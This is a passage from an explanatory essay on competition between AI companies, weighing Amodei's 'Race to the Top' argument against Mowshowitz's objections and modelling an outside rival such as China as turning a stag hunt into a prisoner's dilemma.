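Many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterwards. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Careful firms then hire better people and sell more, which raises R and S.

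OpenAI's quick promise to admit embedded evaluators is a good example of such imitation, but admitting evaluators does little to reduce a firm's lead. So far, there is less evidence that firms copy each other in slowing down, since OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents.

Amodei admits the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz sees this as its main flaw, because a firm that races to set a good example gives its rivals a reason to race too. Amodei says a firm in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one. If so, the strategy is a weaker argument for racing than it first appears. Mowshowitz also suspects some candidates mention Anthropic's safety practices because they think it will help them get hired, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

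### The rival outside the agreement

Two firms that hold back may lose to a third, and American companies usually worry about China. An outside rival lowers R. In the earlier stag hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, suppose an outsider takes 1.5 from each firm when both hold back, but nothing when either races. R falls to 2.5, below T, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump made the political version of this argument in September, when he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", as Condon reports.

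A large lead also lets the leaders slow down for a while without being caught. If the outsider is six months behind and the two firms drop to half the outsider's speed, it needs a year to catch up. If they drop to three quarters of its speed, it needs two years. An outsider that relies on copying the leaders' models would take longer still, because it would have less to copy. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei similarly argues that America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that America has other ways to hold China back, including limits on chip sales.

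These replies justify a slowdown of limited length, but a longer one would need China's agreement. Amodei, quoted by ABC News, argues that if both countries accepted a speed limit on self-improving AI, each would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He also ranks such a limit among the hardest agreements to reach. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping took the much smaller step of agreeing to share information about AI dangers, but neither promised to slow down.
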